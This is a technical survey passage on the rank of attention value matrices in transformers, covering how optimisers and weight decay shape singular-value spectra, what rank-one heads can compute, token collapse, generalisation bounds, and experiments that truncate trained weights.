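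The experiments on MSign are more convincing than the theory. MSign periodically replaces a weight matrix with a version whose nonzero singular values are all equal, scaled to keep the matrix's overall magnitude. Ren and colleagues tested it on four models with between 5 million and 3 billion parameters. All four failed under AdamW alone but trained stably when MSign was applied every 100 steps. In the two smallest models, applying it only to the attention matrices also prevented failure, but applying it only to the feedforward matrices did not. MSign slowed training of the three larger models by 5–7%.

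This intervention shows that flattening the attention spectra prevented these failures, which the earlier drop in stable rank could not show by itself. It doesn't prove that low rank caused them, because flattening a matrix without changing its overall size also lowers its largest singular value, and excessive amplification alone might have caused the failures. Shrinking the whole matrix would be a useful control, since that lowers the largest singular value but leaves the stable rank unchanged. The attention-only test also changed all four types of attention matrix together, so it doesn't show whether the value matrices mattered.

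### Which explanations carry over

The explanation based on small initial weights has the most direct support under Adam. Chen and Luo found that effective rank fell under AdamW without weight decay, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues found low-rank changes under Adam. Adam's rescaling should shorten the delay before queries and keys start to change, since small gradients no longer mean small steps. Chen and Luo still saw the value matrix change first, possibly because the query and key gradients were too small compared with ε, or too noisy, for Adam to rescale them fully.

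The early rank-one phase is less likely to occur under Muon, because the gradient in Chen and Luo's first stage is only approximately rank one and Muon would also amplify the small corrections. Dragutinović and colleagues found that a simplified Muon trains all the heads of a linear attention model at once, which supports the same conclusion.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay also lowers rank with AdamW, so the weight-decay explanation extends beyond gradient descent. But the nuclear-norm argument doesn't carry over to Muon. Under gradient descent, weight decay removes any direction whose gradient is too weak. Muon updates weak and strong directions by the same amount, so weight decay only limits how large each singular value can become. In the earlier diagonal example, a decay of 0.4 lowered the stable rank from 2.2 to 1.6. Idealised Muon with the same decay would keep all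 five directions at their full size, so the stable rank would stay at 2.2.

Sign descent would also keep all five, which seems to conflict with the AdamW experiments. Gradient noise may explain the difference. When random variation in the gradient is much larger than its average, √v stays roughly constant, so Adam's average step is again proportional to the average gradient and weight decay can remove weak directions. Results for sign descent may therefore not apply to Adam.

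The task determines which directions a model needs, whichever optimiser is used. But Wang and colleagues trained models on the same text with Adam and Muon and got different spectra, so the rank at a given point in training doesn't depend on the task alone.

The joint-training explanation has the least evidence beyond gradient flow. The fixed-direction argument also gives rank one under Adam and Muon, but only in the value-softmax model. Varre and colleagues' experiments measured attention, not the rank of value matrices. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses Muon in a one-layer transformer, but the first phase of training fits the map from tokens to outputs on texts of a single token. Attention has only one token to weight in that phase, so the feedback between values and scores cannot begin.

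## What attention with rank-one value matrices can and cannot compute

If training did bring a model's value matrices to rank one, each head could pass on only one number to each token it updates. How much this limits the model depends on how many heads it has, how precise those numbers are, and what the feedforward blocks can do with them. The best-known theorems about low rank in attention limit the rank of the queries and keys. Limiting the rank of the values restricts a model less, because it can compensate with more heads.

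### One head and three tokens

If a head's value-output product is W_O W_V = u wᵀ, its output is u times the attention-weighted average of w·xⱼ over the token vectors xⱼ. For example, the tokens A = (2, 0), B = (2, 1) and C = (0, 1) have two features each. If w = (1, 0), the head copies only the first feature. The table compares this head with one whose value-output product is the identity matrix.

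| Attention | Output with the identity | Rank-one head's multiple of u |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | (2, 0) | 2 |
| All on B | (2, 1) | 2 |
| All on C | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Half on A, half on C | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Half on B, half on C | (1, 1) | 1 |

The rank-one head gives the same output whether it reads A or B. Another w would lose different information. With w = (1, 3), the three tokens have distinct readings of 2, 5 and 3, but an output of 3 could come from reading only C or from putting two thirds of the attention on A and one third on B.

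The second feature can still affect the output through the attention weights. Suppose w = (1, 0) again, and each token's score equals its second feature. The weights on A, B and C are then about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the head writes 1.16 times u. If A were (2, 1) instead, the weights would be equal and the head would write 1.33 times u. The head's output therefore depends on a feature that its value matrix discards, although the head mixes both features into one number.

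### More heads and the skip connection

A layer with H rank-one heads updates a token by

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c_H u_H

where each c is one head's weighted average. The update consists of H numbers and lies in at most H directions. GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, so rank one would cut the limit from 768 directions to 12. *LimiX-2M* (2026), which studies models that read tables, derives a similar count for low-rank inputs. If the token vectors vary along only two directions, H heads together can vary their output along at most 2H.

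Because of the skip connection, the part of the token's existing vector perpendicular to u₁, …, u_H does not change. Rank-one values limit only the information the token receives from other tokens.

If the directions of rank-one heads are linearly independent, a fixed linear map recovers all H numbers, one per head, from the summed update. Cirrincione's claim that later layers can't recover the contributions of individual heads, because they receive only the sum, is therefore too strong for rank-one heads. The skip connection can obscure these numbers, but only if the token's existing vector also uses those directions.

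More heads can fully make up for rank-one values. The singular value decomposition splits a value-output product of rank k into k rank-one pieces. If each piece gets its own head with a copy of the original queries and keys, the outputs add up to exactly what the original head produced. However, replacing one full-rank GPT-2 head this way would take 64 rank-one heads and about 32 times as many weights, because each new head repeats the query and key weights.

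### Yes-or-no answers need one number per token

For some tasks, a higher rank would make no difference at all. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, study a single attention layer that reads n bits and answers yes if r·(output) exceeds a threshold, where r is a fixed vector. A token then affects the answer through a head's values only by the number rᵀW_O W_V xⱼ. It follows that replacing W_O W_V with the rank-one matrix

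r rᵀ W_O W_V / ‖r‖²

leaves every answer unchanged. By the same reasoning, rank k is enough for k such readouts.

What matters in this setting is the number of heads. Before normalisation, the attention weight on bit xᵢ is ρᵢ if the bit is 0 and ρᵢα if it is 1, which one can write as ρᵢ(1 + (α − 1)xᵢ). Both the weighted sum of values and the total weight are therefore linear in the bits, apart from constants, and each head contributes a fraction

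(p·x + b) / (q·x + c)

with a positive denominator. One head can compute exactly the linear threshold functions, which are weighted votes such as "are most of the bits 1?". With H heads, multiplying through by all the denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most H with the same sign. Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is odd, requires degree n and therefore n heads.

If the answer depends only on how many of the n bits are 1, the number of heads needed equals the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from 0 to n. Checking whether between three and six of ten bits are 1 takes two heads, and computing the parity of ten bits takes ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived these theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

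The model has no feedforward block. Adding one could make the rank of the values matter again, because the block could combine many numbers from the same head nonlinearly.

### The bottleneck theorems limit queries and keys

The phrase "low-rank bottleneck" comes from Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020). *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* proves that if the head dimension is at least the number of tokens n, and the token vectors are linearly independent, queries and keys can be chosen to produce any attention pattern with positive weights. With a smaller head dimension, some patterns are impossible. In the paper's example, two tokens have one coordinate each, 1 and 0. The second token's query is always zero, so it must attend evenly to both.

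The head dimension h limits which attention patterns a head can produce on longer texts. The scores form a matrix of rank at most h. The logarithms of the attention weights equal the scores up to one constant per column, so they form a matrix of rank at most h + 1. With a head dimension of 64 and a text of 1,000 tokens, this excludes almost all patterns. The limit does not depend on the value matrix.

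Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained BERT models with 336 million parameters and different numbers of heads. The F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, was 90.9 with 8 heads of size 128 and 90.5 with 32 heads of size 32. In smaller models with eight heads, raising the head size from 32 to 256 improved the score from 88.5 to 90.3, but also increased the number of parameters from 130 million to 218 million. Head size sets the dimensions of queries, keys and values together, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the values' dimension.

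In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) ask whether more heads can compensate for low rank. They study the task of outputting whichever of several random unit vectors is closest to a query vector. One head of full rank d can do this to any accuracy. With heads of rank r, reaching a squared error of ε takes at least on the order of (d/r)^(1/ε) heads. The bound holds even if every head has a full-rank value matrix, so the difficulty comes entirely from the low-rank keys.

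Restricting only the values to rank one is much less limiting on the same task. The correct answer is equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions, but the outputs of H rank-one heads span at most H dimensions, so the average squared error is at least 1 − H/d. However, d rank-one heads with full-rank queries and keys can reproduce the single full-rank head exactly. The number of heads needed therefore grows in proportion to d, however small the error has to be.

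Amsel and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to find the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions. A single layer needed heads of size 64, and even 128 heads of size 32 failed. Together, those 128 heads could write in all 64 directions, which suggests that the queries and keys were the obstacle.

*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers can't solve in-context regression unless the head dimension is close to the input dimension, and attributes this to low-rank scoring. That fits the solution Zhang, Frei and Bartlett derived for the task, in which the key-query product has rank d and the value-output product has rank one.

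Some theorems do limit the values. *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (2026) lists one for a single head that must find a minimum and a maximum at the same time. The bound involves the values' width, precision and range. Precision matters because a narrow head might pack both answers into one very precise number.

### How rank-one heads can represent any function

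Transformers with very small heads can, in principle, approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, given trainable position information. The same five researchers who described the bottleneck had already proved this in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019). Each layer needs only two heads of size one and a feedforward block with four hidden units. With a head size of one, W_V is a single row, so its rank is at most one.

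The construction encodes the whole sequence as one number. Feedforward layers first round every coordinate to a multiple of δ. Attention layers then process the possible values in increasing order. For each value, two heads compute the difference between the largest and smallest entries, and the layer adds 1/δ times that difference to every entry with that value.

If δ = 0.1 and the sequence is (0.2, 0.5), the gap is 0.3, so the first entry becomes 0.2 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.2. The gap is now 2.7, so the second entry becomes 0.5 + 10 × 2.7 = 27.5. Since 27.5 = 9 × 3 + 0.5, this number encodes both the larger entry, 0.5, and its original distance from the smaller one, three steps of 0.1. The sequence (0.3, 0.5) would give 18.5.

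A last attention layer adds 1,000 times the largest entry to both tokens, giving 27,503.2 and 27,527.5. Each token is now a code for both the entire sequence and its own value. Further feedforward layers convert each code into the desired output.

The construction needs a very deep network. For tokens with d coordinates, the attention part takes δ^(−d) + 1 layers, which is about ten billion for d = 10 and δ = 0.1. The feedforward part takes even more, because it has to look up the output for every possible sequence. Yun and colleagues show that approximating arbitrary continuous functions requires this many parameters in the worst case, so most of the network's size comes from having to cover all such functions rather than from using rank-one heads.

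Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, reduce the attention part to one layer with one head. Its query, key and value matrices all have rank one. In the simplest version, all three read the same direction w, chosen so that every distinct token gets a distinct reading. For a token whose own reading is 1, the head returns the softmax-weighted average of the readings z₁, z₂, …:

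(z₁ exp(z₁) + z₂ exp(z₂) + …) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

| Readings in the sequence | Plain average | Softmax average | Largest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 2.67 | 4.79 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.67 | 3.64 | 4 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3.33 | 4.68 | 5 |

Only the softmax average is different for all three sequences. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that this average distinguishes any finite collection of sequences without repeated tokens if the readings are spaced far enough apart. If attention picks the largest score instead, no single layer can do this, however many heads it has. Earlier proofs needed many layers because they treated softmax as an approximation of that rule.

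This construction requires high precision and a large feedforward block. Suppose the sequences are two tokens long and use nine distinct tokens, each with ten coordinates, and that token lengths and spacing are about one. The guaranteed difference between two codes is then about 10^(−150,000), whereas the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is about 10^(−324). The guarantee is only a lower bound, so actual differences may be much larger. To memorise a million sequences of 100 tokens at width 768, the construction uses about 3,000 weights for attention and 154 billion for the feedforward block, though deeper feedforward blocks can reduce the second number.

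Kajitsuka and Sato also trained transformers with this rank-one attention to label names in news text. A one-layer model reached 98.7% accuracy on the training data after 800 passes, and deeper models learned faster. They did not compare rank-one attention with higher-rank attention. Because a model can label many words without context, the result is weak evidence about how much information the heads passed on.

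Universality is compatible with the limit on directions because the universality proofs allow each number unlimited precision. If each number has b reliable bits, a layer with H rank-one heads can give a token at most Hb bits about the other tokens. With 8 bits and GPT-2's 12 heads, that is 96 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so a layer could in principle identify several tokens. Copying a full vector of 768 coordinates at the same precision would take 6,144 bits.

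### Value matrices and token collapse

Value matrices also affect whether tokens become indistinguishable in deep networks. Dong and colleagues proved that this happens in pure attention with small weights. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to attention masks, which limit the tokens each token can read, and to layer normalisation, which they simplify to rescaling each token vector to length one. Their theory leaves out skip connections and feedforward blocks.

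Without normalisation, tokens converge exponentially fast as long as the products of the value matrices stay bounded and some token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. The usual mask in text generation meets the second condition, since every token can attend to the first one. Convergence can be slower if each token attends only to its neighbours, because information then takes more layers to spread.

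With normalisation, whether tokens collapse depends on the value matrices. If these are orthogonal (they only rotate or reflect vectors), suitable starting tokens still converge to a single point. Orthogonal matrices have full rank and equal singular values, so these properties don't prevent collapse.

Other full-rank value matrices can keep tokens apart at any depth. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the first token attends only to itself, the second attends equally to both, and each layer's value matrix maps (x, y) to (x, wx + y), with w greater than one. If w = 2, the first token can settle at (0, 1) and the second at (−0.5, −0.87). The average of the two is (−0.25, 0.07), which the value matrix maps to (−0.25, −0.43), and rescaling to length one returns the second token to (−0.5, −0.87). More generally, Wu and colleagues construct weights for which the tokens have equilibria of every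 rank from one up to the maximum.

A rank-one value matrix could not support such an equilibrium. With one head and no skip connection, a single layer turns every token into a multiple of the same vector u, and normalisation then reduces each token to either u or −u.

Skip connections reverse this conclusion. In the common design where each layer normalises only the copy of the tokens that it reads, a rank-one head can change tokens only along a single direction. A model of GPT-2's shape has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its attention layers could change tokens along at most 144 of the 768 directions. Differences between tokens in the other 624 would remain unless the feedforward blocks removed them. Rank-one values would then protect against token collapse by giving attention fewer directions in which to average the tokens together.

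Wu and colleagues tested their theory on BERT with 32 passages from Wikipedia. With only attention layers, the differences between tokens shrank toward zero. Adding normalisation kept them well above zero in both untrained and trained models. Cirrincione proves that, under mild conditions, normalisation leaves the number of dimensions in which tokens differ unchanged. Tokens could still either collapse or stay distinct, because the number of dimensions doesn't measure how large the differences are.

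### Removing the value matrix

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, replaced the value and output matrices with the identity. They trained 18-layer models of width 768 on computer code, without skip connections around attention. To keep the tokens distinct, they modified the attention pattern so that each token passes on its own vector unchanged at the start of training.

With identity matrices, the model reached a loss of 1.178 and trained about as fast per step as a standard transformer. When He and Hofmann added a learned matrix to each identity, the loss was slightly worse, at 1.194, and the learned part shrank to almost nothing relative to the identity in nearly every layer. In BERT models, removing the two matrices cut the number of parameters by 16%. These models averaged 78.4 on GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 78.9 for the standard design, a difference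 within the noise.

The identity spans the whole layer, so each of the 12 heads copies its own block of 64 coordinates and writes it back to the same place. Each head's value-output product has 64 equal singular values and a stable rank of 64, the highest possible for that head size. These models performed well without any low-rank structure in their values. He and Hofmann also cite Trockman and Kolter's finding that the product of the value and output matrices often has a large identity component in trained transformers, which is hard to reconcile with rank-one heads.

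However, a network without attention skip connections has a special reason to keep the rank high, because its value matrices must carry each token's own vector to the next layer. Twelve rank-one heads would reduce that vector to 12 numbers. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites experiments in which vision transformers failed to train without these connections, which suggests that the identity matrices and modified attention were compensating for a lot.

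When He and Hofmann restored the skip connection, the comparison reversed, and learned value and output matrices did better than identity matrices. So in an ordinary transformer it helps to let training choose which directions to copy, but the experiment doesn't show how many directions a head needs. All the models had between 100 and 300 million parameters.

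## Whether low rank helps a model generalise

Limiting rank may improve a model's predictions on new data, because a model that can represent fewer functions has less room to memorise accidental patterns in its training set. Models often generalise better under conditions that also lower rank, such as small initial weights or strong weight decay. Few experiments separate the effect of rank from the other effects of those conditions, and most of those that do concern feedforward or key-query matrices. The little evidence on trained value matrices suggests that removing many of their directions harms the model.

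### Fewer directions in which to fit noise

A k × d matrix of rank r has kd entries but only r(d + k − r) free parameters. W_V in a GPT-2 head is 64 × 768, so it has 49,152 free parameters at full rank and 831 at rank one.

Suppose the training data determine each entry of such a matrix up to a random error with standard deviation 0.1, and the true matrix has a single direction with singular value 20. Using all the noisy entries gives a total squared error of about 490. Keeping only the top singular direction cuts this to about 8, because the noise can then affect only 831 free numbers. But if the true matrix also has a second direction with singular value 5, dropping it adds 25 to the squared error, while keeping it adds about 9. Low rank therefore helps if the directions it removes contain more noise than signal.

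### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its n training examples. Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, derives one from the number N of functions needed to approximate every function the model could represent to within ε. For maps x → Wx, where W has rank at most r and largest singular value at most B, and the inputs have length at most A,

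log N ≤ r(d + k − r) log(CAB/ε)

where C is a constant. With fewer distinguishable functions, it is less likely that one of them fits the training data by luck. For a single-layer transformer, the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks like 1/√n. However, the rank in that bound belongs to the combined key-query matrix. The value matrix enters only through its norm, so lowering its rank changes nothing.

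Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, cover several layers and include the ranks of the value matrices. They bound the excess error, which is how much worse the trained model does than the best possible one:

excess error ≤ (c/n) (1 + Σ rᵢCᵢ log(bᵢ²/δ²)) + 8κδ + (smallest excess error in the class)

The sum runs over the weight matrices, rᵢ is the rank of the i-th matrix, δ is an adjustable tolerance, and the other letters are constants that depend on the size of the weights and inputs. The first term shrinks like 1/n and grows with the ranks. The last term is the excess error of the best model that satisfies the rank limits, and it can rise as those limits tighten.

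A rough calculation shows how loose this bound is. By Truong's count, Cᵢ has to grow with the width of the matrix, so we can replace rᵢCᵢ with the number of free parameters. A model of GPT-2's shape has about 84 million in its attention and feedforward blocks. The excess error can never exceed 2, but with the remaining constants set to one and δ = 0.01, the bound stays above that until n reaches about three billion independent texts. The shorter OLMo-2 runs in the weight decay experiments trained a model with over ten times as many weights on only about seven million texts. Reducing every value-output product to rank one would remove just 16% of the 84 million parameters. The bound therefore supports the general argument about noise but is far too loose to establish whether low-rank values improve a real language model.

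These bounds also require matrices to have exactly low rank, which trained matrices don't. Truong suggests applying the bounds to a matrix's best rank-r approximation, whose output differs from the original's by at most Aσᵣ₊₁. This works well if the singular values fall quickly, but the value matrices of large models tend to have flat spectra.

### A theory that predicts rank and test error together

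*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) gives exact formulas, rather than bounds, for one attention head in the limit of very long token vectors. The head uses the same matrix for queries and keys, and it learns from synthetic sequences generated with a hidden target matrix. The formulas give the head's training error, its test error and the spectrum of singular values of its trained key-query map. They also give the amount of data at which the head can no longer fit every training example, and the amount it needs to recover the target. The paper reports that the predicted spectra, which include low-rank structure and isolated large singular values, agree qualitatively with those of more realistic transformers.

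In this theory, a head with lower rank can have higher test error. If the strengths of the target's directions follow a power law, the head learns the directions one after another. Suppose the kth direction has strength 1/k. The first direction then makes up 61% of the target's squared size, the first ten make up 94%, and the first hundred make up 99.4%. A head that has learned only the first direction has lower rank but makes larger errors than one that has learned the first hundred.

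The theory concerns key and query weights, so it makes no prediction about W_V. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work to what happens during training, for attention matrices whose rank grows with their width d. When queries and keys share a matrix, the model starts to recover the target after on the order of d² log d examples, which is close to the number of entries in the matrix. The framework can also describe attention-only networks with several layers, heads and value matrices, so a similar calculation for W_V may be possible.

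### Small initial weights and rule learning

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that small initial weights help transformers learn rules, and this work led Chen and Luo to study such weights. In its task, the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Each sequence contains a number x followed by two of these tokens, surrounded by irrelevant numbers, and the model must apply both operations to x.

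Zhang and colleagues trained models on 15 of the 16 ordered pairs. For one of these, (3, 4), they replaced the correct answer, x − 10, with x − 6. They then tested the models on the pair they had left out, (4, 3). If x is 50, a model that combines the two operations answers 40, while a model that treats (4, 3) like (3, 4) answers 44.

The initial weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. A larger γ means smaller weights. For d = 768, the standard deviation is 0.036 at γ = 0.5, a common choice, and 0.005 at γ = 0.8. Models with small initial weights tended to give the answer that combines the operations. With larger weights, models gave the copied answer with nearly 100% accuracy, and deep models with very large weights did poorly even on pairs from training. GPT-2 showed a similar trend.

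These results have two weaknesses as evidence about rules and memorisation. First, Zhang and colleagues trained with nine learning rates for each type of answer and kept the highest accuracy, so their results are better evidence of what a model can learn at each scale than of what it usually learns. Second, the copied answer also follows a rule, that swapping the two tokens makes no difference. This rule holds for all other pairs in the training data because addition gives the same result in either order.

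The models that combined the operations also had lower-rank structure. The rows of their first-layer query matrix, W_Q, pointed in only a few directions, which did not happen with large initial weights. But this finding is about W_Q, not the value matrix, and the experiment did not vary the rank of W_Q separately from the initial scale.

Zhang and colleagues found the same advantage on SCAN and COGS, which test whether a model can combine familiar words in new ways, and on PrOntoQA, a synthetic test of multi-step reasoning. On COGS, both kinds of model scored above 99% on familiar sentence types after 20,000 training examples, but the models with small initial weights did better on new types. In all three comparisons, however, the models with smaller initial weights also had stronger weight decay, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the advantage. On PrOntoQA, for example, one group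 had γ = 0.7 and a decay of 0.1, and the other had γ = 0.5 and a decay of 0.01.

*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) bears more directly on the value matrix. Yao, Zhang and Xu mixed two tasks in one data set of 200,000 sequences. Each sequence contained a key number from 21 to 120, followed by two instruction tokens. If the instructions were between 11 and 20, the answer was the sum of all three numbers. If they were between 1 and 10, the answer was a random number fixed in advance for that combination, so the model could only memorise it. The researchers kept the instruction pairs (11, 13) and (13, 11) for testing.

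The experiment used two-layer transformers with one head per layer, trained at γ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. At γ = 0.3, the training losses on sums and random answers fell at nearly the same rate, while the loss on the test sums barely changed, so the model was memorising the sums too. At γ = 0.8, the losses on the training and test sums fell much faster than the loss on the random answers.

In the model with small initial weights, the largest singular value of the first layer's W_V was much larger than the others. The corresponding direction lined up with the vectors of the sum instructions and was nearly perpendicular to those of the memory instructions. The head was averaging over all earlier tokens at this stage, so it passed on information about the sums but very little about which memory instruction was in the input. The value matrix seems to filter out information needed for memorisation.

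Yao and colleagues trace the difference to the answers that go with each token. While the weights are tiny, the vector of a token s changes according to

dw_s/dt ∝ (P_s − uniform distribution) × (a fixed matrix)

where P_s is the distribution of answers over all sequences containing s. For a sum instruction, this distribution depends on the token. The average answer is 97 when one of the instructions is 11, and 106 when it is 20. For a memory instruction, the answers are spread evenly over the same range whichever token it is. All the memory instructions therefore receive nearly the same update, and the model can't tell them apart early in training.

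Two further experiments suggest that a low-rank value matrix accompanies this preference rather than causing it. Yao and colleagues removed attention, leaving only token vectors and a feedforward network, and the model still favoured the sums when its initial weights were small. They also designed a second memory task, in which the answers were still random but came from a range that depended on the instructions. The model learned this task much faster than the original memory task, although it had no rule to discover. Small initial weights therefore seem to favour tokens whose typical answers differ. Tasks with rules often contain such tokens, but so do some memorisation tasks.

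One could test the effect of rank directly by starting a model with ordinary weights and limiting W_O W_V to low rank, or by starting with small weights and preventing W_V from becoming low-rank. If low-rank value matrices cause the preference for rules, the preference should appear in the first case and weaken in the second.

### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, by Han, Bordt and colleagues, proposes another benefit: greater plasticity, meaning that a pretrained model learns new tasks better through further training. The researchers pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning, commonsense questions and safety training. The table compares the best decay for pretraining with the best decay after fine-tuning on the six reasoning tasks.

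| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model performed noticeably better after fine-tuning. The benefit remained when the researchers varied the learning rates, the batch size and the decay used in fine-tuning. This is good evidence that stronger weight decay helps these models adapt.

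The evidence that rank explains the benefit is much weaker. The researchers conjecture that a lower-rank key-query product keeps the model from fitting noise in the pretraining data, but they did not vary rank separately from weight decay. Weight decay also narrowed the gap between validation and training loss, and it helped a linear classifier read topic and sentiment from the model's internal vectors. The classifier's success was strongly correlated with the model's performance after fine-tuning.

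Low-rank values are an especially unlikely explanation, because a decay of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning in four of the five rows, and the value-output product was still close to full rank at that decay.

### Truncating trained weights

The most direct test is to lower the rank of a trained matrix and leave everything else unchanged. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) do this in *The Truth is in There* with a method they call LASER. They pick one weight matrix in one layer, compute its singular value decomposition, and keep only the largest singular values. They try many combinations of matrix, layer and rank, choose the best on 20% of a task's data, and report accuracy on the other 80%.

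Sharma and colleagues first tried truncating every type of matrix in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and tested it on questions about facts. Heavily truncating the query, key, value or output matrix in a single layer did little harm, but it also improved accuracy little. Truncating feedforward matrices hurt performance in early layers and greatly improved it in later ones, so they limited most of their later searches to feedforward matrices. The table shows some of the accuracies before and after truncation, in per cent.

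| Task | GPT-J | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (CounterFact) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Gender from a short biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

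Some of these gains are large, and none needed further training. But each comes from a truncation chosen for that model and task, so they don't show that a lower-rank model is better in general. On GPT-J's training data, truncating a feedforward input matrix raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0, and truncating an output matrix raised it to 4.9. In the biography task, GPT-J's loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20 even as its accuracy improved.

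The questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation tended to be about facts that were rare in its training data. Before truncation, it often answered them with a common word such as "the". Sharma and colleagues also ran the model with only the directions that truncation had removed, and it produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. They conclude that the small singular values add noise that hides weakly learned facts.

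This can be reconciled with the finding that Muon learns rare facts better than Adam while giving weight matrices a higher effective rank. Both results can hold if learning rare facts takes many directions, while a few other directions in the feedforward layers interfere with recalling them.

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) explain where such interference could come from. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing a trigger token. Half the time, the trigger is followed by a target character that varies between sequences, and half the time by a fixed noise token. To predict the target, the model has to find an earlier trigger and copy what came next. The full model predicted the noise token about half the time, matching its frequency after the trigger in the training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second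 feedforward layer, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98.

The feedforward layer had learned the fixed link from trigger to noise, while attention had learned to copy. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this division of labour can arise in the first training step. The trigger is always the last token, so the number of examples a feedforward layer needs to detect its link to the noise token hardly grows with vocabulary size. The value matrix receives an average over the whole sequence, and the number of examples it needs is proportional to vocabulary size. The link between "in" and "the" in real text is similar to the one between trigger and noise. In a model with a billion parameters given the prompt "Madrid is located in", truncation lowered the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30.

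That example also shows why some of LASER's gains may overstate the improvement. The full model continued the prompt with "the north of Spain". Madrid is in the centre, so the region is wrong, but the answer names the right country, just not in the first word. Chen and colleagues point out that a clearer prompt, ending in "in the country of", produces "Spain" without any truncation.

They also tested truncated feedforward layers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

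| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| Phi-3, truncated | 66.1 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truncated | 46.1 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 53.8 |

Truncation helped with one or two examples and hurt with four or eight. Four or eight examples may already steer the model away from generic continuations, in which case truncation would mainly remove useful information.

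### Truncating the value matrix

Chen and colleagues also study a model without feedforward layers, in which the value matrix must store both the noise and the correct associations. With N possible answers, the noise occupies one direction of the matrix and the correct associations occupy N − 1. For N = 2, they prove that the full matrix keeps predicting the noise token at its training frequency, while its best rank-one approximation predicts the correct answer with probability tending to one.

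The value matrix here does work better at rank one, but this depends on having only two answers, which a single direction can separate. With a vocabulary of 65 characters, the correct associations need 64 directions, and a rank-one matrix would lose nearly all of them.

Truncation also removes the right direction only if the noise has the smallest singular value. If the token vectors are perpendicular and the correct answer's score has grown to a large value a, a short calculation gives singular values of about

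a(N + 1)/(N − 1) for the correct associations, and a√(N + 1) for the noise

For N = 2, these are 3a and 1.7a, so truncation removes the noise first. For N = 65, they are about 1.03a and 8.1a, so truncation would keep the noise and discard correct associations. Rare noise takes longer to reach this point, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that truncation works when the noise level is low.

The size of a singular value is an unreliable guide to how much a direction matters. *Small Singular Values Matter* argues that small singular values in transformer weights can also be important. A direction's effect depends on its singular value times how much the inputs vary along it. If a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1, but the token vectors vary by 0.1 along the first direction and by 5 along the second, its outputs vary by 1 and 5, so the direction with the smaller singular value carries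 most of the differences between tokens.

The value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B seem to depend on many such directions, since accuracy fell to chance when Dewage and colleagues removed some of the weaker ones. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-J tolerated much heavier truncation of a value matrix, but they changed only one layer at a time, so the other layers could have supplied the missing information.

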